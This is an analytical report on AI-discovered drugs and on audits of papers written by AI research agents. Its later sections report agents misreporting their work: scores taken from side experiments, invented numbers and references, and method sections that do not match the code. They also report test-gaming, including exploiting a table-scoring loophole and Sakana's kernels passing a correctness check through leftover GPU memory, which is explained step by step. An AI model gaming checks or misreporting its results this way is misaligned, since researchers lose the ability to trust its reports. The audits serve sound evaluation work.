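Rentosertib has one of the strongest claims to be an AI-discovered drug because Insilico used AI for both the target and the molecule. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its software combined data from scarred tissue with papers and patents, and ranked the enzyme TNIK first among the kinases it considered. Other researchers had studied TNIK for years as a target for cancer drugs, but not for IPF. A second program generated and optimized the molecule. Insilico's chemistry paper also describes work guided by a crystal structure of the enzyme, so the model did not do all of the design.

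The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Insilico's account, *AI Meets IPF*, describes a 12-week randomized, double-blind trial. Eighteen patients took 30 milligrams once a day, 18 took 30 milligrams twice a day, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day and 17 took a placebo.

The primary endpoint was the share of patients who had at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem during treatment, which was 71% on placebo and between 72% and 83% on the drug. Attention went to a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 milliliters (mL) (95% confidence interval, 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval, a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

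The 98.4 mL gain is measured against patients' own earlier measurements. Judging the drug requires comparing the two groups, whose changes differed by 118.7 mL. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% interval of about −10 to 245 mL for that difference, so the data favor the drug but do not quite rule out that it had no effect. This calculation also slightly overstates the evidence for the drug, because it uses the best-performing of the three doses tested.

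One patient may have changed the trial's result. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements in midstage lung disease* reported an average loss of 62.3 mL on placebo when Insilico first announced the results in November 2024. The later paper gave 20.3 mL. Insilico has also published an analysis that leaves out two patients, one of them on placebo, whose lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. Removing one patient who had apparently gained about 650 mL from the placebo group of 17 would change the average loss from 20.3 to 62.3 mL, so the exclusion is a likely explanation for the two figures. Either choice is defensible, but the drug's apparent benefit is about a third larger without that patient.

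The side effects were mostly mild or moderate, but more people stopped taking the drug than the placebo. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the trial, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard IPF drug that can harm the liver.

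These departures make the lung results harder to interpret. In one analysis, Insilico estimated the missing measurements by assuming that patients who left would have fared like similar patients who stayed. That assumption may be wrong if the patients who left were sicker.

Later accounts have overstated the result. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, describes the 98.4 mL as an improvement over placebo. A conference summary, *ERS Congress 2025*, says the treated group gained 188 mL. That figure matches only the patients on the highest dose who were not taking a standard IPF drug. About half of the trial's patients were not taking one, which would be around nine people on that dose.

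A benefit at 12 weeks can also disappear later. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports another trial for lung scarring, in which the higher dose slowed the decline in lung capacity until week 10. By week 26, patients on that dose were losing capacity faster than the control group, at an estimated 157.8 mL compared with 63.6 mL. A benefit in a smaller trial may also not be repeated in a larger one. FibroGen's IPF drug pamrevlumab significantly slowed the decline in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients, but not in a Phase 3 trial of 356.

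Rentosertib skipped Phase 2b and went straight to Phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Insilico dosed the first patient on September 9, 2026. The trial is due to enroll 320 patients and last 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well. Insilico has also been running a Phase 2a trial in the United States. GEN reported that this trial would have about 60 patients and reach its main results around February 2026, but Insilico's Phase 3 announcement relied on the earlier Chinese trial.

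If half of the 320 patients receive a placebo and their results vary as much as in Phase 2a, the margin of error on the difference between the groups will fall from about 125 mL to about 40 mL. Results will probably vary more in a year-long trial, but it should still detect a benefit as large as the one in Phase 2a. It could miss a smaller benefit that would matter to patients. For comparison, *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports differences of 130.1 and 95.6 mL after a year in two Phase 3 trials of another drug.

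A larger Phase 3 trial in the same disease shows why a trend across doses in 71 patients is weak evidence. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a trial of the drug admilparant in about 1,255 people. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of twice that dose was not statistically significant.

The claim that AI found a treatment for IPF is still unsettled. Rentosertib has shown enough promise to justify the Phase 3 trial, but no one independent of Insilico has yet tested whether it works.

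### Baricitinib and COVID-19

The best-tested claim concerns baricitinib, an Eli Lilly drug that doctors already prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis. It works by blocking Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals. In early February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues, most of them at the London company BenevolentAI, proposed in The Lancet that baricitinib might also help people with the new coronavirus.

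The team had searched a knowledge graph, a database that links drugs, genes and diseases using facts software extracts from papers and other sources. They were looking for approved drugs that block AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. The graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the enzyme strongly. The team preferred baricitinib because an ordinary dose should reach a high enough level in the blood and the drug might also calm inflammation in patients' lungs.

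| Trial | Patients | Primary endpoint | Deaths within 28 days, baricitinib vs. control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (US National Institutes of Health) | 1,033 | Met: median recovery in 7 days instead of 8 | 5.1% vs. 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER (Eli Lilly) | 1,525 | Missed: 27.8% got worse, compared with 30.5% | 8% vs. 13% |
| RECOVERY (University of Oxford) | 8,156 | Met: fewer deaths | 12% vs. 14% |

COV-BARRIER missed its primary endpoint but found a large difference in deaths. On its own, that result would have justified another trial, not a firm conclusion. RECOVERY's primary endpoint was death, and it enrolled more than five times as many patients. It found a smaller but significant 13% reduction in the death rate, or about one death prevented for every 80 patients. Most patients in RECOVERY were also taking other effective treatments, such as steroids.

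The FDA authorized baricitinib for emergency use against COVID-19 in November 2020 and fully approved it for hospitalized adults in May 2022. Public bodies with no stake in BenevolentAI have therefore confirmed the claim that the drug could help COVID-19 patients.

The reasoning behind the search has less support, because the trials measured recovery and survival, not whether the drug kept the virus out of cells. Tofacitinib, another arthritis drug, blocks JAKs but has little effect on AAK1. In a Brazilian trial of 289 hospitalized patients, 18% of those on tofacitinib died or developed respiratory failure within 28 days, compared with 29% on placebo. Calming the immune system may therefore account for most or all of baricitinib's benefit. Doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs to calm the immune system, and might well have tried baricitinib without AI. BenevolentAI's search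 gave them a specific candidate within weeks of the first reports of the disease.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further in development than any other new molecule described as AI-designed. The US company Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion up front.

Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two Phase 3 trials of 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 11% to 13% on placebo and 30% on apremilast, according to Pharmacally's *Takeda's Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results*. Differences this large in trials of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. Between a quarter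 and a third of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, and more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60, AJMC (2026) reports. The trials also met all 44 ranked secondary endpoints, according to Dermatology Times (2026).

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on the immune signals behind psoriasis. AI contributed to the molecule but did not find the target. Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which the FDA approved in 2022, already worked by blocking TYK2. Chu, in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, describes it as the first drug of this class. A third trial compared the two drugs directly. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes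 the gap to more selective and longer-lasting blocking of the signals. She led the trial, so her explanation is not independent.

How much credit AI deserves for this success depends on what counts as AI. Schrödinger's software uses machine learning, but it is best known for simulating the physics of how a molecule binds to its target. Chemists can use it, for example, to estimate how much more tightly a molecule would bind if they replaced one atom. The simulation calculates this from the forces between atoms instead of learning it from examples. "Computer-designed" is therefore a safer description of zasocitinib than "AI-discovered".

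The FDA is reviewing Takeda's application and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda owns the drug and ran the trials, so this review will be the first thorough independent check of the data.

### Candidates that companies dropped

A company may stop developing a drug because a trial showed that it does not work, or because the company ran out of money, found the market too small or fell behind a rival. Unlike a failed trial, a business decision is not evidence against the drug. Companies can obscure a failure by saying that they are focusing their resources elsewhere, so it helps to check whether the trial finished and whether the company released the results.

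| Candidate | Disease | AI's part | Last trial stage | Why the company stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Phase 1 | The trial did not meet the company's criteria |
| EXS-21546 | Cancer | Designed the molecule | Phase 1/2 | The company expected too narrow a gap between useful and harmful doses |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Chose the target | Phase 2a | No benefit over placebo |
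| REC-994 | Blood vessel malformations in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Phase 2 | Early signs of benefit did not last |

DSP-1181 received the most publicity. In January 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced it as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They said the research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. The drug acted on a serotonin receptor that older drugs, such as the anxiety medicine buspirone, also target. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1 because the results had not met the company's criteria, but did not publish the criteria or the data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the problem was side effects, low levels in the blood or something else. The trial did not test whether the drug relieved obsessive-compulsive disorder, the condition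 it was meant to treat.

EXS-21546, also from Exscientia, was meant to stop tumors from using a molecule called adenosine to suppress the immune system. The company tested it in healthy volunteers and began a trial in cancer patients, but ended the program in October 2023, partly because it predicted that a dose high enough to work would probably cause too many side effects. Exscientia therefore withdrew the claim that the drug could treat cancer before the trial could show whether it shrank tumors.

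BenevolentAI tested its eczema ointment, BEN-2293, in a placebo-controlled trial of 91 patients. The company had used its software to identify a family of receptors that seemed to drive both the itching and the inflammation of eczema, and developed the ointment to block them. In April 2023, it announced that the ointment had met the trial's primary endpoint, which was safety, but had not reduced itching or inflammation more than the placebo. The next month, BenevolentAI said it would cut up to 180 jobs, about half its staff. Although the company ran the trial itself, the finding is convincing because it went against the company's interests.

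REC-994 had encouraging early results that later faded. The Utah company Recursion grew out of a university project in which researchers disabled a gene linked to the disease in human cells, treated the cells with about 2,100 known compounds, and used software to find those that made the cells look healthy again, including REC-994. In September 2024, Recursion announced that a year-long trial in 62 patients had met its primary endpoint, which was again safety. Brain scans also suggested a benefit. The malformations had shrunk in 50% of patients on the higher dose, compared with 28% of those on placebo.

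With only about 20 patients in each group, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Recursion kept following the patients, and the longer-term data did not confirm the trend. It ended the program in May 2025, partly for that reason, while also cutting other projects to save money.

### Success rates by phase

Individual cases cannot show whether AI-derived drugs do better than others. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the AI-derived drugs that had completed each trial phase by the end of 2023. The usual comparison figures come from a 2021 report by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, on thousands of drug programs followed from 2011 to 2020.

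| Phase | AI-derived molecules that succeeded | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% |
| 3 | Too few to count | | | 58% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in Phase 1, because if the true rate were 52%, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about once in 3,500 tries. But the two groups are not alike. The AI-derived molecules included existing drugs with new uses, whose safety was already known, and many of the new molecules acted on familiar targets. BIO also counts a drug as successful only if it moves on to the next phase, so a drug that a company drops to save money counts as a failure, while a count of completed trials may leave such drugs out.

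Some of the advantage may still be real. Software can predict whether a molecule will dissolve, last in the blood or bind to the wrong proteins, and these properties matter most in Phase 1.

The Phase 2 sample is much too small to support a comparison. If AI-derived drugs succeeded at the industry-average rate, four or more successes out of ten would happen about a third of the time. Buntz says AI-derived drugs succeed at roughly the same rate as conventional ones. The data fit this, but they would also fit a rate half or double the conventional one.

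Whether a trial counts as a success also depends on how success is defined. BEN-2293, REC-994 and rentosertib all met the primary endpoints of their Phase 2 trials, but those endpoints measured safety. BEN-2293 and REC-994 did not help patients enough to justify further development, and rentosertib is still in trials.

Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that 9–18% of AI-derived drugs entering trials would reach the market, up from a range of 5–10%, if these rates held and the drugs did as well as others in Phase 3. That estimate depends heavily on the ten Phase 2 results. Researchers would need about 140 completed Phase 2 programs to distinguish a true success rate of 40% from the average of 29% with reasonable confidence.

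## Re-running research papers written by AI agents

Anyone with the code can often repeat a computer experiment in an afternoon, whereas a clinical trial takes years to repeat. Some AI research agents now run such experiments from start to finish, choosing an idea, writing and running the code, and writing a paper about the results. They usually leave behind their code, data and logs, so an auditor can compare the paper with the work it describes.

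The auditor reruns the code and compares the new scores with those in the paper. They also read the code to check that it does what the method section describes and does not exploit a flaw in the test. Then they check that every reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it. A paper can pass all of these checks and still describe an old idea or a badly designed experiment.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that flaws in AI-written research are easier to detect with the logs and code than from the paper alone.

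### Google's audit of 75 papers

In May 2026, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Chain-of-Evidence (CoE) Audit, which automates most of this work. The Google team used it on four open-source systems built by others and on its own system, also called ScientistOne. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud data centers. All five systems ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them come mostly from the software around the model.

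The audit has four checks:

- **Scores.** The team re-ran each solution on the problem's official scoring program. A paper passed if its score was within 1% of the new average, or within three standard deviations if the scores varied more than that from run to run.
- **Rules.** Language models read the code for signs that it exploited the scoring program or contained ready-made answers, and decided by majority vote.
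- **References.** Software looked up every entry in scholarly databases.
- **Method.** Language models compared the method section with the code, again by majority vote. They ignored simplifications and objected only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm.

People confirmed every failure on the first three checks and a sample of the judgments on the fourth. The score check left out one problem because its scores depend partly on the computer's speed.

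| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | References not found | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 (Sakana AI) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (Google) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

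Across the four systems that Google did not build, 30 of 48 scores (63%) were reproducible, and the method matched the code in 25 of 60 papers (42%).

The scores failed for several reasons. In four of its seven failures, the AI Scientist had taken a score from a side experiment instead of from the code it submitted. One paper reported 25.39, but the submitted solution had scored 22.79. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they needed helper files that were missing when the team re-ran them. The team couldn't confirm results from programs that crashed, but the crashes are not evidence that the system invented those results.

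A paper can report a nearly correct score but describe an algorithm that its code does not run. In a paper on a scheduling method called STAR, AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 3,311, about 3% above the average from re-runs. According to the paper, STAR saved time by using a quick estimate of each schedule's cost, but the code made no such estimate and ran the full simulation every time. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate stages, and the writing stage gets no information about how the code works.

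DeepScientist and AI-Researcher had the most missing references because they relied on the language model's memory. The AI Scientist and ScientistOne retrieved their references from a database and had none missing. AutoResearchClaw's three failures were all the same entry, a real 2013 paper under an informal title. The entry came from a list that people had compiled and shipped with the software.

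The audit checks only that a reference exists, so a real paper passes even if it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Closing it would require comparing each claim with the text of the cited paper.

The rules check also missed some violations. In one research task, the systems had to rearrange a table so that a language model could save work on rows that begin with the same text. They could reorder the columns but not move values into the wrong ones, which might put a customer's city under "name". The scoring program counted rows and characters without checking that each value stayed in its column. AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne all exploited this, but the audit counted only AI-Researcher's paper as a violation. Two of the five AI judges had flagged DeepScientist's paper and one had flagged ScientistOne's, both short of a majority.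 ScientistOne broke the rules in at least one paper, although its official violation count is zero.

ScientistOne failed the method check once, on a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The paper's code was a simple routing procedure that never called a language model. Google's blog post, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives almost the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote.

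Papers written by people also need checking. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems. But in their own results for the data-transfer problem, the best solutions from three of the systems cost 627, 690 and 734, more than the human solution's 626.

The audit is an independent check of the four other systems but not of ScientistOne. Google's team also had to adapt those systems to problems they were not designed for. The AI Scientist needed the most rewriting, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on the rules and method checks. ScientistOne's clean references are more convincing, because anyone can look them up and the system's design explains why they are clean.

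*Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a similar tool, ReAgent, which looks for the code behind each claim in a paper and then runs it.

### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the first version of the AI Scientist in 2024. It said the system could automate machine learning research from the initial idea to the finished paper, for about $15 a paper.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested that version with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers gave the system working code and two starting ideas, and asked it to reduce the energy use of software that recommends films. It added ten ideas and labeled all 12 as new, although several were well-known techniques.

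Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one every time. It also failed to re-run the standard method, which made the new method look better than it was. Model fees for the whole test cost $42, or $6 per paper, and each paper took about three and a half hours of human work. The test covered one topic and one small dataset, so failure rates may differ on others.

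Sakana then built a second version that did not need starting code. In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by this version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as they had agreed to do regardless of the outcome.

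*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) described the experiment. The system's human developers wrote the article that Nature's referees assessed, so its publication does not mean that Nature accepted a paper written by AI.

The claim that an AI-written paper passed a workshop's peer review is confirmed. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. One of the AI Scientist's three submissions was accepted, compared with about two of three expected for typical submissions at the workshop's rate. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

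No one edited the three papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, along with many others. But a user without their expertise would then have to find the good ones.

Sakana AI calls the workshop paper "the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer-review process". "Rigorous" is too strong, because the workshop accepts most submissions. The start-up Autoscience has similarly claimed that its own system, Carl, was first.

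### Sakana's faster GPU code

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The company said the kernels ran common machine learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software.

Outsiders began testing the published kernels almost immediately. One user on X found that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was three times slower than the standard version. The kernel seemed to have passed the correctness test by reusing the standard version's answer.

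A new GPU kernel that does nothing can pass a test and appear extremely fast if the test runs the standard version first and leaves its answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel may then receive the same piece of memory for its own output, where the correct answer is still stored. Filling the memory with unrelated numbers before each run would make such a kernel fail the test.

Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, apologized, and said it would correct the test and revise its paper. The claim as announced is refuted. Sakana had measured both speed and correctness, but its test was faulty, so running it again would have repeated the error.

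Later agents have exploited tests too. In August 2026, *Beyond Final Scores* examined 252 solutions to AI engineering problems, each the best of a model's three attempts. Most solutions combined established techniques. Unusual solutions were more likely to exploit a loophole in the test than to use a new method that worked.

### Unacknowledged copying

An agent can also take its method from someone else's paper without citing it. To find out how often this happens, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 specialists in language technology to examine 50 AI-written documents and search for earlier work that resembled them, in a study titled *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. Of the documents, 36 were new research proposals written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The rest were published examples from other projects, including ten papers by the AI Scientist.

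The specialists scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (the whole method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant the AI had taken a large part of the method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

By this standard, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were plagiarized, including three of the AI Scientist's ten papers. The total is 18 (36%) if it includes six more cases in which the authors could not be reached for confirmation.

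The software that wrote the proposals had its own plagiarism check, which compared each one with similar papers and discarded only about 1%. The check probably missed the copied methods because the proposals described them in new words.

The study does not show that AI copies more often than people do, because the specialists did not examine human proposals in the same way. The researchers who confirmed the copying had an interest in receiving credit. But an earlier study by another group found that experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones when nobody had told them to look for copying. Of the four proposals that group published as examples, one scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study and another scored 4.

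### Kosmos

In November 2025, the company Edison Scientific announced Kosmos, an AI agent that analyzes a dataset and reads related papers for up to 12 hours, then writes several reports. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or the code that produced the result.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of Kosmos's reports by giving expert scientists 102 statements from three of them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find evidence for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

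| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The counts for each type are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages and the total of 102.

An overall accuracy of 79.4% means the three reports contained an average of seven wrong statements each. The synthesis statements, which explain what the results mean, were the least accurate, and they are the most likely to contain a discovery. Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be from about 36% to 77%. Edison also chose the three reports, so they may not be typical. Kosmos ran on language models from 2025 or earlier.

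Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that one Kosmos run did about six months of their work. The company calculated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, or about 707 hours in total. This calculation measures how much Kosmos did, but an experienced scientist might have needed far fewer papers to reach the same conclusion.

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three match earlier findings by people. The company says Kosmos did not read those papers during its runs, but this does not always rule out leakage from training data. The other four are supposed to be new. Scientists checked the analyses behind them, but many of those scientists also co-wrote the Kosmos paper, so these four claims remain unsettled until others test them.

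### Papers by agents from 2026

Differences between models can be large. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial agents each write 39 papers on computer science topics. Pairs of researchers then manually compared all 117 papers with the agents' code and logs.

| Agent and model | Results or settings did not match the files | Faulty references | Experiments too limited |
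|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The percentages are shares of papers with at least one such fault. "Faulty references" includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or other incorrect details, so these figures are not comparable with Google's. Codex was the most accurate partly because it attempted less, and it often described its work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference, although an AI reviewer that saw only the text rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as typical human submissions.

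A harder test came in October, in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Lee, Kim and colleagues recruited ten scientists, most of whom had worked at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 studies that would follow up on their own papers and that nobody was known to have published. One was to find out how much noise a quantum computer can have before a particular calculation fails. The scientists also listed the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet.

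Nine agents each wrote a paper on all 15 problems. They had the original papers, code and data, and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition. Only 21 (16%) passed the integrity check, which tested whether every part of the paper that the judge examined was consistent with the agent's files. Eleven of those were by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, had no papers that passed.

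GPT-6 Astra, the model that did best, was also the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) therefore regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model. The new judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. So GPT-6 Astra's lead is probably not just due to bias toward its own papers, but the 16% pass rate depends heavily on which model is the judge.

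Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers in 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent's program might be 91% accurate on one dataset and 84% on another, but its paper gives 91% for the second.

Searching the files for each number does not catch this mistake, because the number is there. In the sample, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number match its source. It approved 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were properly supported. But it approved only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also correct. A number the program cannot trace therefore needs a person to check it and should not count as an error.

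Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 of the benchmark's published judgments and found that the failures were mainly mismatches between a paper and the work behind it. These can happen without cheating, for example when an agent copies a number from the wrong run. The judges almost never found cheating that looked deliberate, such as typing the desired answer into the code.

Other weaknesses would remain even after a perfect audit. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers graded agents' attempts at the same research questions in July. They gave one attempt a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Re-running its code would presumably reproduce those failures, but a few failures do not justify that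 conclusion.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and grades them by the same standards as people. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analyzing a data center.

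### Experiments that a computer cannot repeat

These audits work because the experiments ran on a computer. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that current agents cannot do natural science on their own, although they are already useful assistants. The paper makes an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds. In materials science, a stability calculation takes hours and gives only an estimate. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result, as the dispute over A-Lab's powders showed.

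Bisht and colleagues give four reasons for their view, using the search for better solid battery materials as an example. First, people still choose the problem, and using AI makes them more likely to choose one that is easy to measure. A system can search for a material that conducts ions well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture.

Second, published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge chemists pick up in the laboratory. Third, companies train models to give answers people like, which pushes the models toward conventional ideas. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers were similar. Finally, most tests of scientific ability require a single answer, while in a real investigation a scientist may have to change course after an experiment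 fails.

Good evidence supports the argument about missing failures. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals, and it predicted the right conditions for new ones better than experienced chemists did. But this result weakens the claim that the problem is inherent in how developers build agents, since laboratories could record their failures and developers could train on them. The models' hypotheses are similar, which is a reason to doubt that they are original, but they can still be correct.

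Bisht and colleagues think autonomous AI scientists are possible with major changes. One proposal is a central registry where researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. Outsiders could then see how many hypotheses had failed for each one a company announced.

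## How many claims were confirmed, narrowed or withdrawn

Without such a registry, the only way to see how AI discovery claims have fared is to count the publicized ones. Of the 42 in the table below, 17 were confirmed, nine were narrowed, six were withdrawn, one was refuted and nine are undecided. Excluding the undecided claims, 17 of 33 (52%) were confirmed as announced.

Results announced together share one row in the table and one verdict. Withdrawn claims include drugs that their developers dropped and the paper that MIT disowned. The table leaves out benchmarks, audits of research agents, Lean proofs of theorems people had already proved, and results that came up only as background to another case.

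"Time" runs from the announcement to the first convincing outside verdict or the withdrawal. "Partly" means only some of the claim held up, and "open" means no outsider has settled it. A dash means the entry doesn't apply or nobody examined the point. For the AI's part, "unchecked" means the account comes from the claimants, and "smaller" means public evidence indicates a smaller role for the AI than the announcement or publicity described.

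| Claim | Date | Field | Check and checker | Time | Correct | New | AI's part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 factored | Sep 2026 | Cryptography | Multiplication; anyone | 1 day | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| RSA-896 factored | Sep 2026 | Cryptography | Multiplication; anyone | Same day | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Origin of the curve seeds | Oct 2026 | Cryptography | Calculation; Valsorda | 15 days at most | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
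| Attack on HAWK | Jul 2026 | Cryptography | Specialist reading; a cryptographer, HAWK's designers | 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications | May 2025 | Mathematics | Calculation; Dumas and colleagues | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems | Oct 2025 | Mathematics | Specialist reading; Bloom | Days | Yes | No | Smaller | Withdrawn |
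| Erdős Problem 333 | Dec 2025 | Mathematics | Literature search; a site user | Hours | Open | No | Unchecked | Narrowed |
| Erdős Problem 728 | Jan 2026 | Mathematics | Lean, literature search; mathematicians | 1 month | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Aletheia's Erdős answers | Jan 2026 | Mathematics | Literature search; outside experts | Weeks | Yes | Partly | Unchecked | Narrowed |
| First Proof, six proofs | Feb 2026 | Mathematics | Specialist reading; organizers and others | 6 days for one | Open | — | Unchecked | Undecided |
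| Unit-distance counterexample | May 2026 | Mathematics | Specialist reading; nine mathematicians | Not recorded | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Two-thirds of zeta zeros | Aug 2026 | Mathematics | Specialist reading, second proof; Lamzouri and others | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Unchecked | Confirmed |
| Astra's ten results | Aug 2026 | Mathematics | Lean, specialist reading; Miller and others | 5 days | Yes | Partly | Smaller | Narrowed |
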